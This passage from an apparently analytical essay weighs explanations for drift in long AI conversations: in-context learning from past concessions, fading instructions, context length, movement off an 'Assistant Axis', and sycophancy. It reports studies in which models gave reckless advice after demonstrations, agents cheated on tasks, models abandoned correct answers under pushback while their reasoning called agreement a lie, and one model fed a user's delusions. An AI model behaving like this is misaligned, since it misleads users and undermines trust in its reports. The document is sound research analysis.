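The brief warning in Anthropic's many-shot experiments had a similarly strong effect. In both cases, though, the added text changed what the examples appeared to be and also gave the model an instruction with some authority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for their own test, which did not include requests optimised to get around the system message. The result shows how much framing can matter, but it doesn't establish a general defence.

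### Models and contexts where the effect fades

The effect of demonstrations varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations, about a third of Gemini's rate. Kimi K2.5 did so 6.2% of the time after demonstrations of false beliefs but hardly ever after financial ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses.

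Those zeros come from a small screening test with 32 responses per condition, so the true rate of misaligned responses could be as high as about 10%. The test rules out an effect as strong as Gemini's in these three models, but not one as weak as Kimi's.

Liu and colleagues also tested open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, some of them with up to 128 shots. Demonstrations did not consistently have more effect than documents. Most of these models refused or became incoherent instead of copying the reckless advice. Qwen3-32B did give some misaligned responses after 128 sports examples, but documents (7.7%) had almost as much effect as demonstrations (9.6%).

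Other open models were more susceptible to a different kind of example. Li, Dai and colleagues gave four of them eight openly evil answers to general questions, then tested them on 2,000 prompts from real chats. The models' responses averaged 17.5 on a 100-point scale of harmfulness. The models had to generalize less from these examples than from reckless investment tips, because the examples already showed an assistant that was evil on every subject. Anthropic's study similarly found that harmful examples on mixed topics carried over to a new topic, but examples about discrimination alone did not.

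The same study offers a possible test of the theory that examples in the context work like temporary fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful responses most often on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. With the eight evil demonstrations, the correlation was +0.43, so harmfulness tended to rise with distance instead. But both sets of distances appear to be measured from the insecure code, so the comparison can't show whether the effect of demonstrations fades with distance from the demonstrations themselves.

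The number of examples raises a further difficulty. More examples produced more harmful answers in the many-shot experiments, but in Gemini the effect of the financial demonstrations shrank:

| Shots | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, % of coherent responses | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that refusals rose as the context grew. The Bayesian formula predicts the opposite, because every added example fits the same pattern. Perhaps a long series of reckless answers is easier for the model to recognise as harmful. But the test used only one collection of examples, so the rise could also come from the particular examples or from the length of the prompt. On the left side of the table, two demonstrations were enough for the full effect. If a few concessions worked the same way, drift would not need a long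 conversation.

### How much of this carries over to drift

The comparison of demonstrations with documents gives the drift hypothesis some support, because the same words had a large effect when presented as behaviour to continue and almost none when presented as material to read. The result for assistant turns is some evidence against the hypothesis, because they most closely resemble a real conversation but had little effect by themselves.

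Users may sometimes supply the missing cue without meaning to, for example by saying "now do the same for this one" after receiving a glowing review. On Gemini, an explicit request to continue raised misalignment by about 45 points, and a casual remark might have some of the same effect. But the more explicit the remark, the more it counts as an instruction rather than a cause of drift.

These experiments also measured spread to *unrelated* questions, while drift concerns the same kind of request. In the story example, the equivalent test would check whether an assistant that had overpraised five stories then gave reckless advice about moving abroad. The assistant could easily give sound advice about the move and still overpraise the sixth story.

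*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gives some reason to expect a stronger effect when a conversation stays on one subject. When the same question came up in several conversations, Llama 3.1's answer was generally more likely to vary between them if each conversation had kept to one topic. This is only indirect evidence that the history had more influence in single-topic conversations.

Liu and colleagues ran one test on the same subject, but with documents instead of assistant turns. They had Gemini answer questions about finance and sports using retrieved documents, of which 26% were harmful for finance and 46% for sports. Under a neutral framing, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. Asking Gemini to follow the behaviour in the documents raised these rates to 18.8% and 54.5%. Exposure alone therefore had little effect, even when the bad advice was relevant.

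In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, labelling the text as information barely reduced cheating. When a header said that the record of teammates' work was for information only, 80% of GPT-4.1 agents still cheated, compared with 86% without the header. The results may differ because the teammate's code gave the agents a way to pass, whereas bad investment advice gives a model no reason to use it. The belief experiments also found that models can change their stated opinions after reading a book. The near-zero results for documents therefore shouldn't be generalised to everything a model reads.

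Liu and colleagues concede that generic instruction following could also explain their results. A model that follows instructions will give harmful answers when asked to continue harmful text and safe answers when asked to continue safe text, even without a special tendency to imitate its own past. In one of their experiments, a plain description of a misaligned character, with no examples, produced 68.8% misaligned responses in finance, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations.

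Instruction following explains the demonstrations less easily because they contained no explicit request to continue, though an open slot after eight answers comes close to an instruction. Liu and colleagues also looked inside a model, gpt-oss-20B, but the results did not settle the question. They found a direction in the internal activations that distinguished harmful text with a request to continue from the other conditions. Pushing the model away from this direction reduced misaligned responses from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but the effect was no clearer than that of pushing it in random directions.

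A more direct test of drift would use the story reviews, placing the same generous verdicts either in the assistant's own turns or in excerpts from other reviewers. The prompt would then ask for a review of a new story, without any request to continue the earlier text. If only the assistant's own turns raised the opening verdict, neither exposure to the verdicts nor an explicit instruction could explain the difference. If both raised it equally, the assistant might have learned from the text what passes for a good story.

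## Other explanations of drift in long conversations

An assistant could learn from its past concessions and still drift mainly for other reasons. Its instructions might lose influence as the conversation grows. A long context might weaken the effect of its safety training, regardless of the content. An emotional subject might shift it away from its usual character, or post-training might have left it too ready to agree. Most of these explanations are compatible with in-context learning, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

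### Fading instructions

Developers usually place their instructions at the start of the context, in the system message. Attention weights sum to 1, and these instructions share that total with more text as the conversation grows. If a model attended equally to every token, a 100-token instruction would receive 10% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 1% in a context of 10,000.

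Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system message, such as one telling it to reply in French or sound joyful. At each round, they swapped the user's message for a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the instruction, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction as the rounds went on.

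To find out why, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in the smaller Llama 2 7B. Its attention to the system message stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Equal attention to every token would have produced a smooth decline. Amplifying attention to the system message made the model more stable and reduced its performance less than two other methods did. But they concede that their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. Stronger attention to an instruction would also help under almost any explanation of drift.

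In the same experiment, the model also gradually adopted the *other* copy's instruction, even though its context contained replies written under that instruction but not the instruction itself. Fading can't explain this, because a model that had merely lost its own instruction would go back to its default behaviour. Inferring a rule from examples is in-context learning, though here the examples came from the user's side of the conversation.

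Fading and in-context learning can both be true. Attention that the instruction loses goes to other text, which may include past concessions. The two explanations make different predictions about neutral conversation. If fading is the cause, ten pages of harmless chat should weaken an instruction as much as ten pages of concessions.

The explanations also predict different timing, since fading should be gradual. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash-Lite kept to constraints while developing ideas with a user who applied pressure. Their average score fell by 0.21 at the second turn and by only 0.03 over the next three turns. Gemini accounted for nearly all of the drop. A drop this early looks more like a reaction to pressure than like fading or slowly accumulating examples.

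Restating the instruction tests this more directly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. The scores started at about 26 to 28.

| Reminder | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
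|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two general sentences | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description of the student | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about the specific behaviours that had drifted | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover two schedules, one fixed and one that intervened only after a measured drift. Neither schedule was clearly better overall.

Each reminder stayed in the context for a single reply, and its effect was short-lived. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average across intervals with a full restatement and fell by 5.2 across those without one. This fits the fading account, in which nearby text has more influence.

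The size of the recovery fits less well. The last rated segment on the fixed schedule came right after a full restatement, yet its score was only half the starting value. This is partly because only one of the segment's two replies had the restatement in its context. But by then the context also contained twelve of the student's earlier replies, many with few symptoms, and these may have served as examples. Leins and colleagues did not test this, but they could by editing the earlier replies to put the symptoms back.

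The fading explanation also requires that the model was given an instruction in the first place. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents with no assigned persona discuss 36 personal themes, and the agents' scores on personality questionnaires still shifted. Larger models drifted more, which resembles Anthropic's finding that larger models learn faster from examples. In the story example, too, the assistant's initial candour comes from post-training rather than from text at the start of the context, so fading attention to that text can't explain why the candour disappears.

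### Length alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that whether several open models kept refusing harmful requests depended more on the length of the context than on its content.

The effect of length is the most serious challenge to the drift hypothesis, because an experiment that adds examples normally adds length too. If length causes the drift, the rising curves in the many-shot experiments are weak evidence that models learn from the examples. A conversation full of candid reviews would then weaken an assistant's candour as much as one full of inflated reviews.

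Differences between models may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues mainly tested Llama and Qwen models, whereas Anthropic's most detailed results come from Claude 2.0. The content of the examples clearly mattered in Claude 2.0, where examples about discrimination alone hardly affected requests about deception. If a model's safety training included few long conversations, its refusals may fail in any long context, so the examples would add little to the effect of length.

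The measures also differ, since Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers while Anthropic's power laws describe negative log-likelihood. Whether a reply is a refusal often depends on its first few words, so anything that affects those words can change the count. Negative log-likelihood covers the whole answer, including its style, which the model can pick up from the examples. Length could therefore have more effect on the count, and examples more effect on the likelihood. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also counted harmful answers.

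Both effects could also occur together. In the Bayesian formula, length might shift the prior log-odds toward drift while each example adds evidence, so a model in a long context would need fewer examples to reach the crossover point. An experimenter could separate the effects by filling contexts of equal length with different numbers of inflated reviews. If only length matters, the model's next verdict should be the same in every context.

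Longer contexts make some models refuse more and others refuse less. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents with contexts padded to as many as 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%, and GPT-5's stayed high.

The agents also became less competent. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Grok's fell to zero. An agent that refuses less but can't complete the task is not more compliant in any useful sense. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals.

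These results support length as a cause of unreliable behaviour, but they do not explain why an assistant would drift specifically towards what the user wants. The largest losses also came at lengths that a conversation about a few short stories would rarely reach. In more ordinary conversations, content seems to matter more than length. In the experiment that replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral placeholders, padding the placeholders to the original length made hardly any difference.

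### Movement away from the assistant persona

A model trained on human writing can imitate many characters, and post-training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. Drift might be a gradual departure from that character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the residual stream over its replies in each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model's state is.

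They then generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and with three different simulated users.

This account predicts that drift depends more on the topic of the conversation than on how many concessions the model has made. A user's emotional disclosure could cause drift even if the model had conceded nothing, whereas in-context learning would cause drift only if the text already contained a pattern for the model to continue.

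Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. They could predict the position of the next reply fairly well from a numerical summary of the latest message's meaning (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but they could hardly predict the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

Being able to predict drift from the latest message is evidence against slow accumulation, but weaker than it first appears. The messages in a therapy conversation are therapy-like throughout, so the latest one also indicates what the earlier ones were like. A better test would be whether adding the model's earlier replies improves a prediction that already uses the latest message.

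A position far from the assistant end also makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

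To test whether the movement causes the behaviour, the researchers limited it directly, a method they call activation capping. Let h be the residual stream at some layer, v the direction of the axis with length 1, and τ the lowest position they allow. They replace h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 2. A state at position 3 doesn't change, because the minimum is 0. For a state at position 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 units of v and moves the state to 2. The formula changes h only along the axis.

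Applying this limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. There is less evidence on gradual drift, only a few replayed conversations. In one, Qwen had come to encourage a user's growing delusions about AI consciousness. Given the same user messages with the limit applied, it responded cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

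So a model's position on the axis affects what it does, but the cap doesn't show what moved the model there. Past concessions are one possible cause. Under the Bayesian formula, examples and direct changes to a model's activations add to the same log-odds, and planted harmful examples have shifted models' internal representations in other experiments. The model's position on the axis therefore seems to be less a rival cause than a result of several causes, including the user's latest message and the model's own earlier replies.

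One replayed conversation shows how hard these causes are to separate. Qwen left the assistant range when prompted to play a broker of illegal financial information. It returned after the user had asked for enough ordinary explanations, and then refused the next harmful request about half the time. Qwen's ordinary replies may have served as new examples of assistant-like behaviour, or each ordinary question may have brought the model back on its own. Editing Qwen's replies while keeping the user's messages the same would help distinguish these explanations.

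The axis may also be a poor measure of flattery. "Reviewer" and "evaluator" are among the roles closest to the assistant end, and conversations about writing caused little movement along it. An assistant could review stories more and more generously without leaving its usual character.

### Pressure without earlier concessions

Sycophancy is a simpler explanation. Post-training may leave a model inclined to agree with users, so the model gives in when they push. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are already overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers.

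Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found an increase from the base model to the final one in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. But in OLMo 3, preference training added only 2.2 percentage points, while the reinforcement learning that followed added 11.7. The two studies used different measures, but in both, the tendency is in the weights before the conversation starts.

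The best evidence for this account comes from conversations in which the assistant had not yet conceded anything. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking that question alone changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, isolated the effect of one line of pushback in eleven recent models. Each context contained a short moral dilemma, the model's own verdict, the user's pushback and a request to answer again. A control version left out only the pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, while Claude Opus 5 did not move. A model's sensitivity to a stated opinion hardly predicted its sensitivity to a challenge without one, so there may be no single tendency to give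 in.

The same study provides some evidence that models stay consistent with their past replies. On dilemmas where a model sometimes gave one verdict and sometimes the other, it switched from a verdict planted in its earlier turn only about half as often as it would have if answering afresh. Adding reasons to the planted verdict reduced switching further. When the user confidently stated an opposing opinion, however, the reasons reduced switching by only 3 percentage points on average, so a user's next message can still outweigh the influence of a model's earlier reply.

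The timing of concessions also favours sycophancy over accumulation. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examined 2,453 cases in which a model had adopted the user's answer by the end of the conversation. In 84% of them, the model first adopted that answer after a single push. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), pressure increased with each turn, but models that had not yet conceded were still most likely to do so at the first challenge. This was true in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question set.

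Still, the feedback loop described earlier also predicts this decline, because each refusal makes the next one more likely. Selection could produce it too, since conversations in which the model is easily persuaded end early in a concession, leaving those in which it is hardest to persuade.

Longer conversations nevertheless produce more concessions in total. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted each challenge to the previous reply. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations about false beliefs in which the tested model had endorsed the belief by a given turn. The percentages include two to eight conversations per model that were counted as endorsements because the model failed to state the correct fact at the outset.

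| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

Longer conversations mainly gave Claude more opportunities to give in, rather than making it more likely to do so at each turn. Of the 58 conversations in which it had held firm through turn 5, 20 failed in the next five turns. Of the 30 in which it had held firm through turn 15, only two failed in the next five. Gemini is the clearest exception, because 42 of the 49 conversations in which it had held firm through turn 5 failed by turn 10. The cause could have been an accumulation of the user's arguments as easily as of the model's partial concessions.

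Tang and colleagues also scored how firmly each reply held its position. A weakened reply did not reliably predict a later collapse. This is some evidence against the drift hypothesis, which predicts that a weakened reply will act as an example and make further weakening more likely.

Models also take back concessions. In one condition of *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the user's mood changed during the conversation. In about half of the conversations where GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.3 had conceded, the model no longer gave that endorsement by the fourth turn. This should be rare if a single concession reliably led a model to keep conceding.

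Where Tang and colleagues could inspect a model's reasoning when it gave way to the user, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one example, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie, but its reply agreed anyway. Simple ignorance can't explain those cases, but in-context learning still could, because a model can represent the right answer and still continue a pattern of agreement.

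Overall, these studies favour sycophancy as the reason a model gives up a particular claim under pressure, but they don't show what happens with the next claim. *SPINE* ends each conversation at the first collapse, and in the other studies the argument stays on the same question. In the story example, the next claim would be the model's opening verdict on a new story. If sycophancy is a reaction to pressure, it should not affect that verdict once the pressure stops, whereas in-context learning should. However, a model might also anticipate the user's displeasure, which would affect the new verdict without any copying.

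The two explanations fit together well, because pressure can supply the first concession that the feedback loop needs.

### Settling instead of accumulating

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, rather than getting worse indefinitely as one might expect if every concession made the next more likely.

They compared a tested model with GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and a statement of the user's original goal. Their measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token. They describe its course from turn to turn as

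Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − reminder

Here D is the divergence, and g is its systematic tendency to rise or fall. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the changes between turns. If b is negative, high divergence tends to come down again, and the equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero:

D\* = −a / b

With a = 10 and b = −0.5, for example, the equilibrium is 20. A conversation that starts at 10 moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them.

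The evidence for a stabilising force is weaker than the formula suggests. If divergence only fluctuated at random around 20, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted slope would then be about −1 and the estimated equilibrium 20, even though nothing had drifted or recovered. In the more realistic of the two tests, divergence stayed in a narrow band from the early turns to the late ones. Much of that divergence may reflect a lasting difference between the tested model and GPT-4.1. By contrast, the simulated students that Leins and colleagues studied were still drifting after 28 turns, though on a different measure.

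Drift that settles would still be consistent with in-context learning, because the Bayesian curve flattens once the demonstrated behaviour is almost certain, and the feedback loop ends in either steady concession or steady refusal. The accounts differ on whether the end state depends on the conversation's history. Conversations with different beginnings should converge if there is a single equilibrium, but in a feedback loop one early concession can lead to a different end state.

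Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models on 20 controversial topics and turned each reply into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started in a region shared with other models and moved towards a region specific to that model. This also happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

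One of the statistics behind this claim is uninformative. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average squared distance equals

spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

so the ratio is above 1 for practically any two sets of points. Two sets with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and most of the models scored between 1.5 and 2.4. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence.

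If models do have characteristic end points, that suggests drift comes more from tendencies stored in the weights than from the particular history of a conversation. In-context learning could still move a model towards its end point, because each reply adds more of the model's own style to the context and the model then continues that style. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This influence must come through the context.

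### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* compares several accounts of drift in real working sessions. Its main test used a Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. This left the original session unchanged, so one question couldn't influence the next.

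A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the reserved manner of an AI assistant. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length, which is evidence against length as the cause of the drift.

Over a larger set of 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Neither a gradual loss of attention to instructions nor a slow accumulation of concessions easily explains this pattern. In-context learning could explain it if a small amount of real conversation is enough for the model to recognise the kind of text it is continuing, so that more of the same adds little.

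In long sessions, software also replaces earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the drift came from copying the exact wording of earlier replies, compaction should reduce it, but the average change across 169 compactions was only −0.03 points. The summary may preserve enough of the session's character to keep the drift going. Still, this result fits a general response to the type of conversation better than a response to the number of individual examples.

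Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back close to the top score. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then showed the correct response to a simple command. Recency could explain why so little text outweighed a session of thousands of steps. Similarly, the single refusal prevented most harmful answers when it came after the request.

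However, the correction is less convincing as evidence about persona. Telling a model that it has no preferences and then asking for its favourite programming language nearly supplies the answer. On four other tests, which measured whether models kept to a required format, the correction improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points. That was no more than the improvement from a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's identity, so the correction seems to work as a general reset.

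The size of the drift is also uncertain. In the larger study, the main judge model's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.165 points, but other judge models' scores differed even on the direction of the change. The judges' rankings of which models drifted most were more consistent. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

The comparison of 23 models is limited as evidence for the drift hypothesis mainly because every model continued the same session, which a Claude model had written. The results show that models can take on the manner of a transcript, but the study did not test whether all 23 would drift in the same way after sessions they had written themselves.
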